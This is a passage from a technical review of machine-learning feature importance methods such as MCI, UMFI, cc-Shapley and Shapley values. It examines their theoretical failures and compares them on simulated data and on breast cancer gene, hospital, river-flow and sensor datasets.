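2. A feature that a model ignores must score zero for that model, so each feature scores zero for one of the models.
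3. Both features must then score zero for the data as well.
4. If every score is zero, the Shapley properties imply that ν is zero on every subset, although each feature predicts the outcome perfectly.

The researcher has to give up one of the demands. Agreement between data and models seems the easiest, because the two models are perfect for different reasons and neither describes the data completely.

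### Where the removal of dependence fails

An ideal S_f does not always exist. One does exist for the two medical tests that are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, if half the patients have the disease. S_f can then be a record of whether the two tests agree. They agree 82% of the time whatever the first result is, and the first result and the agreement together reveal the second result. But if only 30% of patients have the disease, the second test is positive for 74% of patients with a positive first test and 14% of those with a negative one. Relabelling the results can't make these two distributions equal, so the only S_f independent of the first test is a constant, which keeps none of the second test's information.

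Even when an ideal S_f exists, the score can be hard to interpret. When half the patients are ill, knowing only whether the two tests agree gives no information about the disease, so the first test gets credit for all 0.742 bits that the tests provide together, although its MCI is only 0.531.

The three conditions also don't determine S_f uniquely. Let f and x be independent fair coin tosses and let Y = x. The obvious choice, S_f = {x}, gives f a score of 0. But f XOR x is also independent of f, so S_f = {f XOR x} is allowed too. This set alone gives no information about Y, but adding f reveals Y, so f scores one bit despite being independent of the outcome. Janssen and colleagues mention that the ideal set is not unique, but they only consider rescaling it, which would not affect the score. The definition needs a further rule, such as changing the other features as little as possible.

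In practice the removal is often incomplete. Janssen and colleagues tested this by training random forests to predict each feature from the others before and after the transformation. For 50 breast cancer genes, regression left much of the dependence in place, while optimal transport removed all that the forests could detect. However, optimal transport also distorted the genes more. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1, most transformed genes scored between 0.6 and 0.9 against their original values, and some scored as low as 0.37. On data from 643 river catchments, where the forests could predict every feature from the others with an R² of at least 0.65, neither method removed all the dependence. The resulting ranking still agreed with earlier studies of river flow.

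If the removal has no effect, S_f is the set of all the other features, and UMFI is the ablation score. UMFI then has the same problems as that score, giving almost nothing to near copies and 0.5 to the unrelated feature A.

UMFI scores also vary more than MCI scores from one run to the next, because each is a single difference between two trained models. The gene tests below confirm this variation. Janssen and colleagues suggest averaging many runs, which is practical because each run needs few models. Averaging removes the randomness from training, but not the error from studying one particular group of patients.

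### When the data cannot settle the matter

UMFI gives A the right score in the normal example but not in a binary version. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the binary version to show that another score can be positive for an unrelated feature. Let A and Y be independent fair coin tosses and let B = A XOR Y. A and B are independent, so UMFI has no dependence to remove. A's score is therefore the gain from adding A to {B}, which is one bit.

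No other score computed from data could do better in general. If instead A and B are the independent tosses and Y = A XOR B, the three variables have the same joint distribution. A helps to cause Y here but has nothing to do with Y in the earlier case, yet any such score must give A the same importance in both. The theorem on UMFI avoids this problem by assuming faithfulness, which both cases violate because each contains a cause and an effect that are independent of each other.

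*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) concludes that importance scores need causal knowledge. In its main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is a collider because both carbohydrates and diabetes raise it. In this example, a patient with a glucose level of 135 has a 66% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with the average carbohydrate value of 60, but a 0.3% chance after one with a value of 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Shapley values for single patients therefore make a big breakfast look protective against diabetes.

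Their remedy is to change how the other features enter the calculation. An ordinary gain compares predictions when someone observes the context S. In a cc-Shapley value (causal context Shapley value), one imagines setting the features in S by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes:

gain of f = E[Y | f, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The score averages these gains using the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets a patient's glucose by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast doesn't help predict diabetes, and breakfast gets a score of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the outcome in the causal graph also gets a score of zero.

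Applying the idea to explained variance in the example B = A + Y gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.75. Taking the largest gain instead of the average, as MCI does, would give A 0 and B 1. Unlike UMFI, both versions credit B for the information it adds about Y once A is known, because nothing causes A, so setting its value is equivalent to observing it.

Martin and Haufe tested the change on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each. They compared a feature's regression coefficient alone with its coefficient when a second feature was observed or intervened on. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient nearly unchanged. They also used measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph is known, with the protein PKA as the outcome. Considered alone, high levels of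 another protein, PKC, were associated with slightly higher PKA. The Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, while the cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the theory, since several colliders connect the two proteins, but the result can't show which score is more accurate because the true importance of PKC is unknown.

The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and in its present form it needs a model for every subset of features, as the exact Shapley value does. Above all, it needs the causal graph. In the linear simulations, an algorithm could recover the graph from the data because the noise was not normally distributed, but Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge. A scientist studying thousands of genes rarely has such a graph, and she may be ranking the genes because she doesn't know what causes what.

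## Tests on simulated data

In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula for the outcome, so she can check a ranking against the truth. Catav and colleagues ran two simulations to compare MCI with older scores, and Janssen and colleagues ran four to compare it with UMFI. The formulas are simple enough to work out many of the exact scores by hand, which helps separate faults in a score from errors in estimating ν.

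### Many copies of a strong signal

The simulation of correlated features by Catav and colleagues starts from three independent standard normal variables and the outcome

Y = 3A + 2B + C.

The features are copies of A, B and C, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. One version of the data has a single copy of each variable, and the other has 12 copies of A, four of B and one of C. ν is the variance of Y minus the threefold cross-validated squared error of an elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The correct ranking puts the copies of A first and C last.

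They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by a term that depends on ties. With one copy of each variable, every method they report scored a perfect 1.00. With 17 features, MCI scored 0.68, while the retrained Shapley value, SAGE and the elastic net coefficients all scored −0.68.

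A score of 0.68 looks like moderate agreement, but it is the highest possible here. The 17 features form 136 pairs. In 72 of them both features are copies of the same variable, so the correct ranking ties them, and only 64 pairs have a correct order. Estimated scores hardly ever tie exactly. If they put all 64 pairs in the right order, tau-b is

64 / √(64 × 136) ≈ 0.686,

which the published table seems to cut off at 0.68. MCI therefore agreed with the truth completely, and the other three methods reversed it completely.

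The exact scores, in units of explained variance, show where the reversal comes from.

| Feature | Copies | MCI | Single-feature score | Shapley value | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | 12 | 8.65 | 8.65 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Each copy of B | 4 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0.99 | 0.013 |
| The copy of C | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A contributes nine units of variance, split among its 12 copies. B contributes four units, split among four copies, and C contributes one unit and has one copy. The exact Shapley values therefore put A's copies last, but B's copies come out slightly ahead of C, and tau-b would be −0.60. The experiment found C ahead of B, probably by chance, since the two scores differ by only 3%. A's rank also depends on its number of copies. With eight instead of 12, each copy would have a Shapley value of 1.12 and rank first.

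Catav and colleagues report that the single-feature score did as well as MCI. This had to happen, because a noisy copy never contributes more alongside other features than it does alone, so ν is submodular. The experiment is good evidence against using Shapley values to rank correlated features by strength, but a researcher with data like these could train 17 one-feature models instead of computing MCI.

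### A three-way interaction with copies

The other simulation by Catav and colleagues is one that the single-feature score can't handle. They drew six features from the uniform distribution between −1 and 1 and set

Y = sign(f1 × f2 × f3).

The outcome is an XOR of three signs, and f4, f5 and f6 are irrelevant. The data contain f1 plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.05) instead of f1 itself. A second version adds two more noisy copies of f1. ν is the test accuracy of a neural network with three layers of eight nodes, trained on 70,000 cases and tested on 20,000.

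The single-feature score was zero for every feature in both versions. In the version without extra copies, the other methods all gave equal importance to f1, f2 and f3. With the extra copies, only MCI kept the scores of the f1 copies as high as before. Exact scores for the same problem without noise show how large the differences are.

| Feature | MCI | Shapley value | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
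| f1, no copies | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| f1 and each of two copies | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0 |
| f2 and f3, no copies of f1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| f2 and f3, two copies of f1 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.5 |

A copy of f1 raises accuracy only if it is added after f2 and f3 but before the other two copies, which happens in one ordering out of 30. Its Shapley value is therefore a tenth of f1's value before it was copied.

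For every copy of f1, the context was {f2, f3}, so a scientist could learn from it which two features f1 works with. A search limited to contexts of one feature would have given every feature a score of zero.

This is the strongest result for MCI of the six simulations, because it is the only one where MCI succeeds and the single-feature score, the ablation score and the Shapley value all fail. The result doesn't seem to depend on the network. When Catav and colleagues used random forests instead, MCI and the retrained Shapley value hardly changed, although SAGE changed more.

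However, these tests used far more data than most scientists have. With this much noise in f1, no rule can be right more than about 98.0% of the time, or 98.8% with three copies to average. The network reached 97.2% and 98.5%, so its estimates of ν on the full sets were nearly exact. Researchers with data on a few hundred patients can't expect estimates this accurate.

### Four simulations for UMFI

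Janssen and colleagues used smaller datasets, with four features and 1,000 observations, and repeated each simulation 100 times. ν is the share of variance that a random forest of 100 trees explains in cases left out of training. Variables in the table are independent and standard normal unless stated otherwise.

| Simulation | Features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Independent interaction | x1, x2, x3, x4 | x1 + x2 + sign(x1·x2) + x3 + x4 |
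| Correlated interaction | x1 = A + B, x2 = B + C, x3 = D + E, x4 = E + G | The same formula |
| Near-duplicate | x1, x2, x4, and x3 = x1 + very small noise | x1 + x2 |
| Collider | x1, x2 = 3x1 + δ, x3 = x2 + S, x4 = Y + γ | Y = S + ε, with S unobserved |

In the collider simulation, δ is uniform between −1 and 1, ε is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and γ has an exponential distribution with mean 1.

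With four features, MCI needs only 15 models, so its failures here can't come from a search that missed the right subset. In a supplement, Janssen and colleagues also tested the ablation score and two versions of permutation importance, which measures how much worse a trained model predicts when one feature's values are shuffled. One of the two, the conditional version, shuffles the values only among cases where the other features are similar.

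**Independent interaction.** x1 and x2 should score higher than x3 and x4 because they also produce the sign term, and every method ranked them that way. The exact MCI, UMFI and ablation scores are all 2 for x1 and x2, and 1 for x3 and x4. Only the single-feature score, which was not in the comparison, would not have reflected the interaction. It would have been 1 for all four features.

**Correlated interaction.** The formula is the same, but x1 and x2 now have a correlation of 0.5, and so do x3 and x4. MCI gave all four features about the same score. UMFI, the ablation score and both versions of permutation importance scored x1 and x2 clearly higher than x3 and x4. The exact scores confirm that the error comes from MCI and not from the random forests.

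| Score | x1 and x2 | x3 and x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature score | 4.55 | 4.50 |
| MCI | 4.55 | 4.50 |
| Shapley value | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Ablation score | 2.34 | 1.50 |
| UMFI | 5.29 | 4.50 |

A moderate correlation is enough to cause the earlier problem of redundancy hiding synergy. x1 explains 4.55 units alone but adds only 2.34 once x2 is known, so MCI uses 4.55, which reflects almost none of the interaction.

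The plain ablation score also gets this ranking right, and it gave x1 and x2 about three percentage points more of the total than UMFI did. The simulation is therefore evidence against MCI, but it doesn't show that UMFI is needed.

In the **near-duplicate** test, x1 and x2 contribute equally to the outcome, and x3 nearly repeats x1. x1 and x2 should still have equal scores, and MCI and UMFI gave them nearly equal scores. The ablation score and conditional permutation importance gave x1 and x3 scores near zero, while ordinary permutation importance split the credit between x1 and x3.

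MCI also gave the irrelevant feature x4 more than 5% of the total in most runs, while UMFI gave it close to zero. The exact MCI of x4 is zero, so the excess probably comes from the upward bias of taking the largest of several noisy gains, even though each feature here can be added to only eight subsets.

In the collider test, x2 and S both cause x3, and S also causes the outcome, Y. Because x1 and x2 are unrelated to Y, Janssen and colleagues want them to score zero. MCI gave x1 and x2 together more than half of the total importance. UMFI gave them approximately zero and gave most of the rest to x4. The ablation score and both permutation scores also gave x2 substantial importance.

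If ν allows only linear prediction rules, the exact scores are as follows.

| Feature | Single-feature score | Ablation score | MCI | UMFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| x4 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Subtracting x2 from x3 reveals S, which explains why x2 has such a high MCI. The feature x1 is a less precise substitute for x2. Together, x1 and x2 get half of the total MCI, close to the experimental result. The table also shows that the single-feature score does as well as UMFI on this simulation.

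### Changing the model

Janssen and colleagues repeated the four simulations with extremely randomized trees, a faster variant of random forests that chooses its splits more randomly. The main results held. MCI still failed to separate the interacting features in the correlated case and still gave credit to x2 in the collider case.

MCI also seemed to improve in places, but not every improvement was real. In the collider simulation, the score of x1 fell almost to zero, the value that Janssen and colleagues consider correct. However, the exact MCI of x1 is far from zero, since x1 adds about 0.65 units when it joins x3. The new trees must have failed to learn this combination, so their estimate of MCI was worse even though it was closer to the desired value. In the near-duplicate simulation, the score of x4 fell below 5%, which was a real improvement.

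Small differences between the two versions of UMFI also depended on the settings. In the near-duplicate simulation, the version based on linear regression gave x1 and x2 the closest scores with random forests, while the version based on optimal transport did so with the new trees. But Janssen and colleagues had also reduced the size of the groups used for optimal transport from 150 cases to 30, so the change of trees may not be the reason.

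### How far the designs decide the results

Each group tested its score on the problems the score was designed to solve. Catav and colleagues simulated redundant copies, with and without an interaction. Janssen and colleagues added two cases missing from those tests, colliders and interactions between correlated features. The four UMFI simulations omit two obvious alternatives, the single-feature score and the Shapley value. The next table includes both, using exact scores. "Yes" means the score gives the result Janssen and colleagues want.

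| Score | Independent interaction | Correlated interaction | Near-duplicate | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature score | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MCI | Yes | Barely | Yes | No |
| UMFI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

UMFI is the only score that passes all four tests, which is an advantage over either simple score alone. It would also match MCI on the three-way interaction if the copies of f1 were exact, because removing the dependence on one copy would eliminate the others and leave f2 and f3 unchanged.

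But none of the simulations contains the cases from the last section where UMFI fails, such as the binary collider or a feature that is the XOR of two others. The UMFI simulations mostly use normal variables and sums, for which linear regression removes dependence well.

The "correct" answers also depend on what the score is for. In the collider simulation, x2 improves a prediction that already uses x3, so its MCI score is consistent with the axioms. The test shows that the axioms are unsuitable for someone looking for features related to the outcome. Similarly, the copies of A should rank above C only if the scores of the 17 features don't have to add up to a fixed total.

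The results on correlated interactions and irrelevant features are harder to defend in this way. A scientist who wants to know how useful a feature is would presumably want its score to reflect interactions, and no one would want x4 to receive credit in the near-duplicate simulation.

### Simulations by other researchers

A limited search for work from 2024 to 2026 found no independent simulation that includes MCI or UMFI by name. Several simulations of related scores are still relevant to these two methods.

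Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, simulated ten kinds of data with 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. They used samples of 50, 500 and 5,000 cases and repeated each setting seven times. For each kind of data, they listed which features are irrelevant under several definitions, such as having no association with the outcome, adding nothing to the other features, or having no causal effect. These lists often differ. For example, in a chain like the earlier one from X1 to Y, the first features cause the outcome but add nothing once the last feature is known.

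If one counts the earlier features in this chain as irrelevant, SAGE did worse than every other method, because it credits them for helping when the later features are missing. MCI would credit them for the same reason. Under the causal definition, crediting them would be correct.

The experiments by Raskutti and colleagues also show that gains from interactions are hard to estimate. The ablation score should detect features that matter only in pairs, such as when the outcome depends on the product of their signs. With 500 cases it failed, because the boosted trees didn't learn the interactions well enough. MCI relies on the same kind of retrained model, so it would probably have had trouble too. The 70,000 training cases in the three-way simulation therefore seem important to MCI's success there.

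They also tested MinShap, which scores a feature by its smallest gain. When each useful feature had a close but noisy copy, MinShap gave all of them zero, although the useful features still had small positive gains. Raskutti and colleagues explain that taking the minimum of noisy estimates biases the score downwards. MCI is biased upwards because it takes the maximum.

Other simulations define true importance in a way that would count against MCI. In *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) count a feature as important only if it appears in the formula for the outcome. Their score averages a feature's gains over only the most accurate quarter of the models they sample, which partly answers the objection that most subsets predict too badly to be worth considering. In a simulation where some features acted through others, their score and the ablation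 score put all the weight on the features in the formula, while SHAP, which explains a single trained model, put 70% on them. MCI would also credit the features outside the formula, as Catav and colleagues intend.

However, the ablation score had the worst result of the five methods on one of the strongly collinear datasets. The angle between its scores and the true weights was 0.62, compared with 0.28 for the new score and 0.45 for SHAP. So removing one feature at a time isn't enough to measure importance when many features overlap, even by a standard that favours features in the formula.

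*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) contains the closest thing to an outside test of MCI's maximum. It uses simulated data to test Hi-Fi, the method from the last section that splits a feature's largest gain into parts. The simulation includes two pairs of features for which Hi-Fi finds synergy. The features in one pair are independent of each other and interact in the formula for the outcome. Those in the other pair affect the outcome only through a sum, and their synergy comes from their correlation.

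Two features can be each other's context even when the formula only adds them. If Y = X1 + X2 and the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, each explains 0.25 of Y's variance alone but adds 0.75 once the other is known. Each feature therefore has an MCI of 0.75, with the other as its context. So a scientist who finds a context like {f2, f3} in her own data can't conclude that the features interact in the formula, as they did in the three-way simulation. She could check by fitting a model without interactions, as König and colleagues do.

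## Tests on real data

Real data come without a formula for the outcome, so nobody can calculate the correct scores. Researchers have instead compared MCI's rankings with existing scientific knowledge, or changed the set of features to see whether the rankings stay the same. Most of these tests use one dataset of breast cancer patients.

### Ten known genes among fifty

The dataset records the activity of 17,814 genes in 571 patients, each with one of four subtypes of breast cancer, and the task is to predict the subtype. To avoid overfitting, Covert and colleagues selected 50 genes, ten known to be associated with breast cancer and 40 chosen at random. Catav and colleagues used the same 50 genes and considered a ranking better if it placed the ten cancer-associated genes higher. They based ν on the log loss of a logistic regression, which predicted the right subtype for 74% of patients using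 all 50 genes.

Their measure of quality was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines. A known gene at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 point for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. Random genes earn nothing. The NDCG for the top k is the number of points earned there divided by the highest number possible. For example, if known genes take the first two places but not the third, the NDCG for the top three is

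(1 + 0.63) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) = 0.77.

| Score | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Single-feature score | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| SAGE | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Retrained Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ablation score | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Random order, on average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

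We can calculate from these figures how many known genes each method ranks near the top. MCI and the single-feature score each put four in the top five, one more than the Shapley value and SAGE. In the top ten, MCI, the single-feature score and the Shapley value each have seven, SAGE has six and the ablation score has three. The Shapley value has all ten known genes in its top 20, one more than MCI.

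The tie between MCI and the single-feature score matters more. With logistic regression and these genes, 50 one-gene models did as well in the top ten as the search through as many as 1.6 million subsets. Catav and colleagues conclude that these genes have no significant synergies that logistic regression can detect. Logistic regression only adds up the effects of the genes, so it could not have learned an XOR between two genes even if one existed.

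Their preprint repeats the test with five random seeds. MCI scored between 0.83 and 0.93 for the top 20, which corresponds to finding eight, nine or all ten of the known genes. The Shapley value scored 0.88 every time. SAGE varied far more, from 0.70 to 1.00 for the top three. In one run, it beat every MCI run for the top five, the top ten and the full list.

Covert and colleagues had tested the 50 genes differently, by retraining models on several thousand subsets and checking how closely the sum of the scores in a subset tracked the model's performance. The correlation was 0.87 for single-feature scores, 0.86 for SAGE and −0.04 for ablation scores. This test predated MCI, but single-feature scores again did at least as well as a more complex method, SAGE.

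### How reliable the list of known genes is

NDCG counts the ten known genes as right answers and the other 40 as wrong. But the ten are on the list because they are associated with breast cancer, while the task is to tell subtypes apart among patients who all have it. A gene could raise the risk of every subtype equally and so not help to distinguish them.

Some of the random genes may also be informative. The one that SAGE ranked highest, SLC25A1, has a documented association with lung cancer. Random forests predicted the subtype with an accuracy of 0.79 on the original data and 0.76 after Janssen and colleagues shuffled the values of the 40 random genes among the patients. The difference is small for 571 patients, but it suggests that the random genes contain some information about the subtype. A method could therefore lose points for correctly ranking one of them highly.

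Checking the top genes against the literature is not much better. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) ranks genes by how well they predict breast cancer subtypes defined by PAM50, a test that uses the activity of 50 genes. It supports its top ten by noting that a significant literature links each one to breast cancer. ESR1 came first under every method compared, but it is one of the 50 genes in PAM50, so it helps define the outcome. Researchers have also studied so many genes in connection with cancer that a much worse ranking might pass the same check.

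### Replacing the other genes

Catav and colleagues ran a second experiment that doesn't require a list of right answers. They kept the ten known genes and added 40 new genes, drawn from the 4,596 whose correlation with every known gene was at most 0.2. They did this five times and compared the resulting rankings of the ten known genes by Kendall distance, the share of the 45 gene pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

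| Score | Mean Kendall distance | Pairs in opposite orders, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| MCI | 0.03 | About 1 |
| Retrained Shapley value | 0.23 | About 10 |
| SAGE | 0.28 | About 13 |
| Ablation score | 0.34 | About 15 |

MCI and the Shapley value both ranked all ten known genes above the 40 companions every time. They differed only in how much the order among the ten depended on which companions were present.

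Weakly correlated genes can disturb the Shapley ranking this much because many weak correlations can add up. If 25 independent genes each have a correlation of 0.2 with a known gene, together they explain all of its variance (25 × 0.04 = 100%). The companions in the experiment were surely not independent, so they would have explained less, but 40 of them could still share a lot of information with a known gene.

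The comparison leaves out the single-feature score. Its distance would have been zero if each gene's model used the same patients for training and testing, because a gene's score does not depend on the other genes.

### Copying the top feature

In the preprint, Catav and colleagues also tested how copies of a feature affect each method's ranking. They took the feature each method ranked first, added three copies of it to the data and ranked the features again. They did this for the 50 genes and for six public datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection for machine learning. The table shows how much the rankings changed for the five datasets with the clearest comparison, measured by a version of the Kendall distance that also works for the top of a list.

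| Dataset | Features | MCI, top 3 | Shapley, top 3 | MCI, full list | Shapley, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer genes | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Online shopping | 17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The top three features under MCI never changed. Under the Shapley value, the copied feature always lost a large part of its score, but it lost first place only in the gene, heart disease and wine data. It stayed first by a small margin in the German credit and bike rental data, and by a large margin in the online shopping and bank marketing data because its original lead there was so large.

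In the gene data, copying BCL11A moved the third-place gene to first in the Shapley value ranking. According to the NDCG scores, that gene was one of the 40 random ones.

MCI's ranking changed more than the Shapley value's in two of the full lists in the table, slightly for online shopping and clearly for wine quality. The wine distance of 0.18 means that about ten of the 55 pairs switched order, all involving features below the top five. Adding copies cannot change the exact MCI scores, so the changes must come from errors in the estimates. Catav and colleagues suspect the same cause for the smaller changes in the gene data. Features near the bottom of a list often have similar scores, so small errors can reorder them.

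These experiments therefore mainly test whether the estimates are good enough to preserve duplication invariance. The estimates were good enough for the top three features. The single-feature score had a distance of zero throughout.

### Red blood cells and bloodstream infections

Exact copies are artificial, so Catav and colleagues also used a dataset with natural correlations. It contains hospital records of 7,889 patients with a bloodstream infection, and the task is to predict who will die. Medical experts chose 20 features. ν is the area under the ROC curve of a boosted-tree model, which reached 0.80 with all 20. A model with many more features reached 0.82 in the original study, *Predicting bloodstream infection outcome using machine learning* (2021) by Zoabi, Kehat and colleagues.

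Catav and colleagues scored the red blood cell count with and without five other closely related features, including haemoglobin and the average amount of haemoglobin per cell, using 16,384 random orderings. Without the five features, the area under the curve fell only to 0.78.

| Score | Red cell count's score after adding the five features | Change in rank | Average rank of the correlated features |
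|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.32 times as high | Up one | 7.3 |
| Retrained Shapley value | 0.54 times as high | Down one | 9.8 |
| SAGE | 0.53 times as high | Down two | 10.3 |

The red cell count ranked fifth or sixth under all three methods before the change, so the differences come from the added features. SAGE also gave haemoglobin a score near zero and average haemoglobin per cell a negative score. Catav and colleagues call these results clinically troubling, although they note that one can compute such values from the other features. For instance, haemoglobin per cell is total haemoglobin divided by the red cell count.

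The multiples are harder to interpret than they look. Before comparing the two settings, Catav and colleagues rescaled each method's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A feature's rescaled score can therefore rise because its original score rose or because the lowest or highest score changed. If the original MCI score did rise, the red cell count may be more useful in combination with the new features, since someone who knows the haemoglobin per cell can multiply it by the count to get total haemoglobin. The rise could also be noise, because adding five features creates many more subsets from which to take the largest estimate.

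The Shapley value also responds as its definition implies, since it shares credit among features that carry the same information. The experiment therefore shows that correlation has a large effect in ordinary medical data, but it can't show what the red cell count's score should be.

Stability alone is weak evidence for a score, because a method that ranked genes alphabetically would be perfectly stable. In the preprint, the ablation score ranked the 50 genes in the same order for all five random seeds, but had only one known gene in its top five.

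### Shuffled genes and exact zeros

To make the correct scores for the 40 random genes more certain, Janssen and colleagues shuffled each gene's values among the patients, so that any relation to the cancer subtype would be due to chance. They checked whether each method gave the ten known genes positive scores and the shuffled genes scores of exactly zero. They ran the test 200 times, each time with a random sample of 500 patients, and used each gene's median score.

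ν was the accuracy of a random forest. They computed MCI from contexts of at most two genes (soft 2-size submodularity), and UMFI with either linear regression or optimal transport.

| Method | Known genes with a positive score | Shuffled genes with a score of zero | True negative rate | Relative variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, contexts of up to two genes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 0 | 6.6% |
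| UMFI, linear regression | 10 of 10 | 39 of 40 | 0.975 | 41.9% |
| UMFI, optimal transport | 10 of 10 | 31 of 40 | 0.775 | 28.5% |

By this standard, MCI classified only the ten known genes correctly, an overall accuracy of 20%. But MCI scores each gene by its largest estimated gain, which is biased upward, so it is almost certain to fail a test that requires scores of exactly zero. Even if a shuffled gene had just ten independent estimated gains, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that none was positive would be less than one in 1,000.

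More runs don't solve the problem, because the median of many positive numbers is still positive. But in UMFI scores, errors from different runs can balance out. After 5,000 runs, which took less than ten hours, both versions of UMFI gave all 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero.

The test is therefore weak evidence about MCI's ranking. MCI and both versions of UMFI ranked the known genes similarly, with BCL11A and SLC22A5 at the top and TEX14 last among the ten. A fairer test would check whether every known gene scored above the highest-scoring shuffled gene. Still, the failure means that a scientist who finds a small positive MCI score can't tell from the score alone whether the gene matters. She could add shuffled genes to her data to see how high an irrelevant gene scores, but she would have to train more models.

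UMFI's relative variation is larger partly because it scores the shuffled genes more accurately. Janssen and colleagues calculated relative variation by averaging the interquartile range of each gene's scores over the 50 genes and dividing by the average median score. UMFI's average median is low partly because it correctly gives most shuffled genes a score of zero, and MCI's is higher partly because it scores them too high.

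Simpler methods had mixed results on the same test. Permutation importance gave 29 of the 40 shuffled genes a score of zero, almost as many as UMFI with optimal transport. The ablation score gave all 40 a zero but missed two of the known genes. Conditional permutation importance ranked some shuffled genes above known ones such as CDK6.

Janssen and colleagues repeated the comparison without shuffling. MCI gave all 50 genes a positive median, while UMFI gave zero to 14 of them with linear regression and to 10 with optimal transport. They consider UMFI's result better because it is unlikely that all 40 random genes share information about breast cancer. Their argument is reasonable, but without shuffling nobody knows which genes should have scored zero.

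### Running times

Janssen and colleagues also timed the methods on a laptop-class processor with 12 parallel threads. They used the gene data and generated random features when they needed more than the 50 genes.

| Method | Features processed in one hour |
|---|---|
| MCI, all subsets | 19 |
| MCI, contexts of up to two features | 130 |
| UMFI, optimal transport | About 3,000 |
| UMFI, linear regression | About 4,000 |

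MCI required about 524,000 models for the 19 features. For 50 genes, the version of MCI with small contexts took 205 seconds, at about 100 models per second. At that speed, the exact calculation would take around 350,000 years. UMFI took 3 seconds, the ablation score 1.8 seconds and permutation importance 0.05 seconds.

Even the small-context version would take about 300 years for all 17,814 genes at the same speed. UMFI's running time grows somewhat faster than the number of features. If it grew with the square of that number, one run of the linear regression version on all the genes would take about 20 hours. That is feasible, but averaging hundreds of runs to reduce the variation would not be.

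### River flow

The largest UMFI experiment outside genetics used 29 measurements of climate, soil, geology, terrain and land cover to predict average yearly streamflow in 643 US river catchments. The trees explained 91% of the variance. Average precipitation and aridity had the strongest relationships with streamflow, while bedrock permeability and soil porosity were always among the least important features.

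This ranking agrees with earlier studies, as Janssen and colleagues point out, but any reasonable method would probably find that rivers carry more water where it rains more. Precipitation and aridity took the top two ranks even though they overlap, since aridity is calculated partly from precipitation. Because of that overlap, both would probably have had low ablation scores.

### Images, traffic and video

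Cheng and colleagues used MCI to choose among whole data sources, each of which counts as one feature. They had three datasets:

- Handwritten digits, with each image cut into 49 small patches or nine larger ones. The task is to identify the digit.
- Readings from 45 traffic sensors around San Francisco on 440 days. The task is to identify the day of the week.
- Short video clips with 20 visual and five acoustic sources. The task is to judge whether the speaker's sentiment is positive, neutral or negative.

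According to their theory, MCI is close to the single-feature score if the sources share little information once the outcome is known. They checked this by estimating the average mutual information between sources, with and without knowledge of the outcome.

| Data | Average shared information | Average shared information given the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 2.187 | 0.078 |
| Traffic sensors | 0.626 | 0.223 |
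| Video | 0.064 | 0.069 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the sources are approximately independent given the outcome. However, their theory requires a limit that holds for every pair of separate sets of sources, and an average can be low even if a few sources interact strongly.

The image figures also look wrong. By the earlier identity for redundancy and synergy, the information that two patches share can exceed what they share given the digit by at most the information that either patch alone provides about the digit. The average patch would therefore have to provide at least 2.187 − 0.078 = 2.11 units. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only 3.3 bits, or 2.3 if the unit is the nat. Such a high average seems implausible, since patches at the edge of an image are mostly blank. At least one of the two estimates is probably far off.

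Cheng and colleagues relied on the assumption to calculate only each source's single-feature score, which they used as its MCI score. They then compared MCI ranking, which takes the sources with the highest scores, with greedy selection, which adds sources one at a time.

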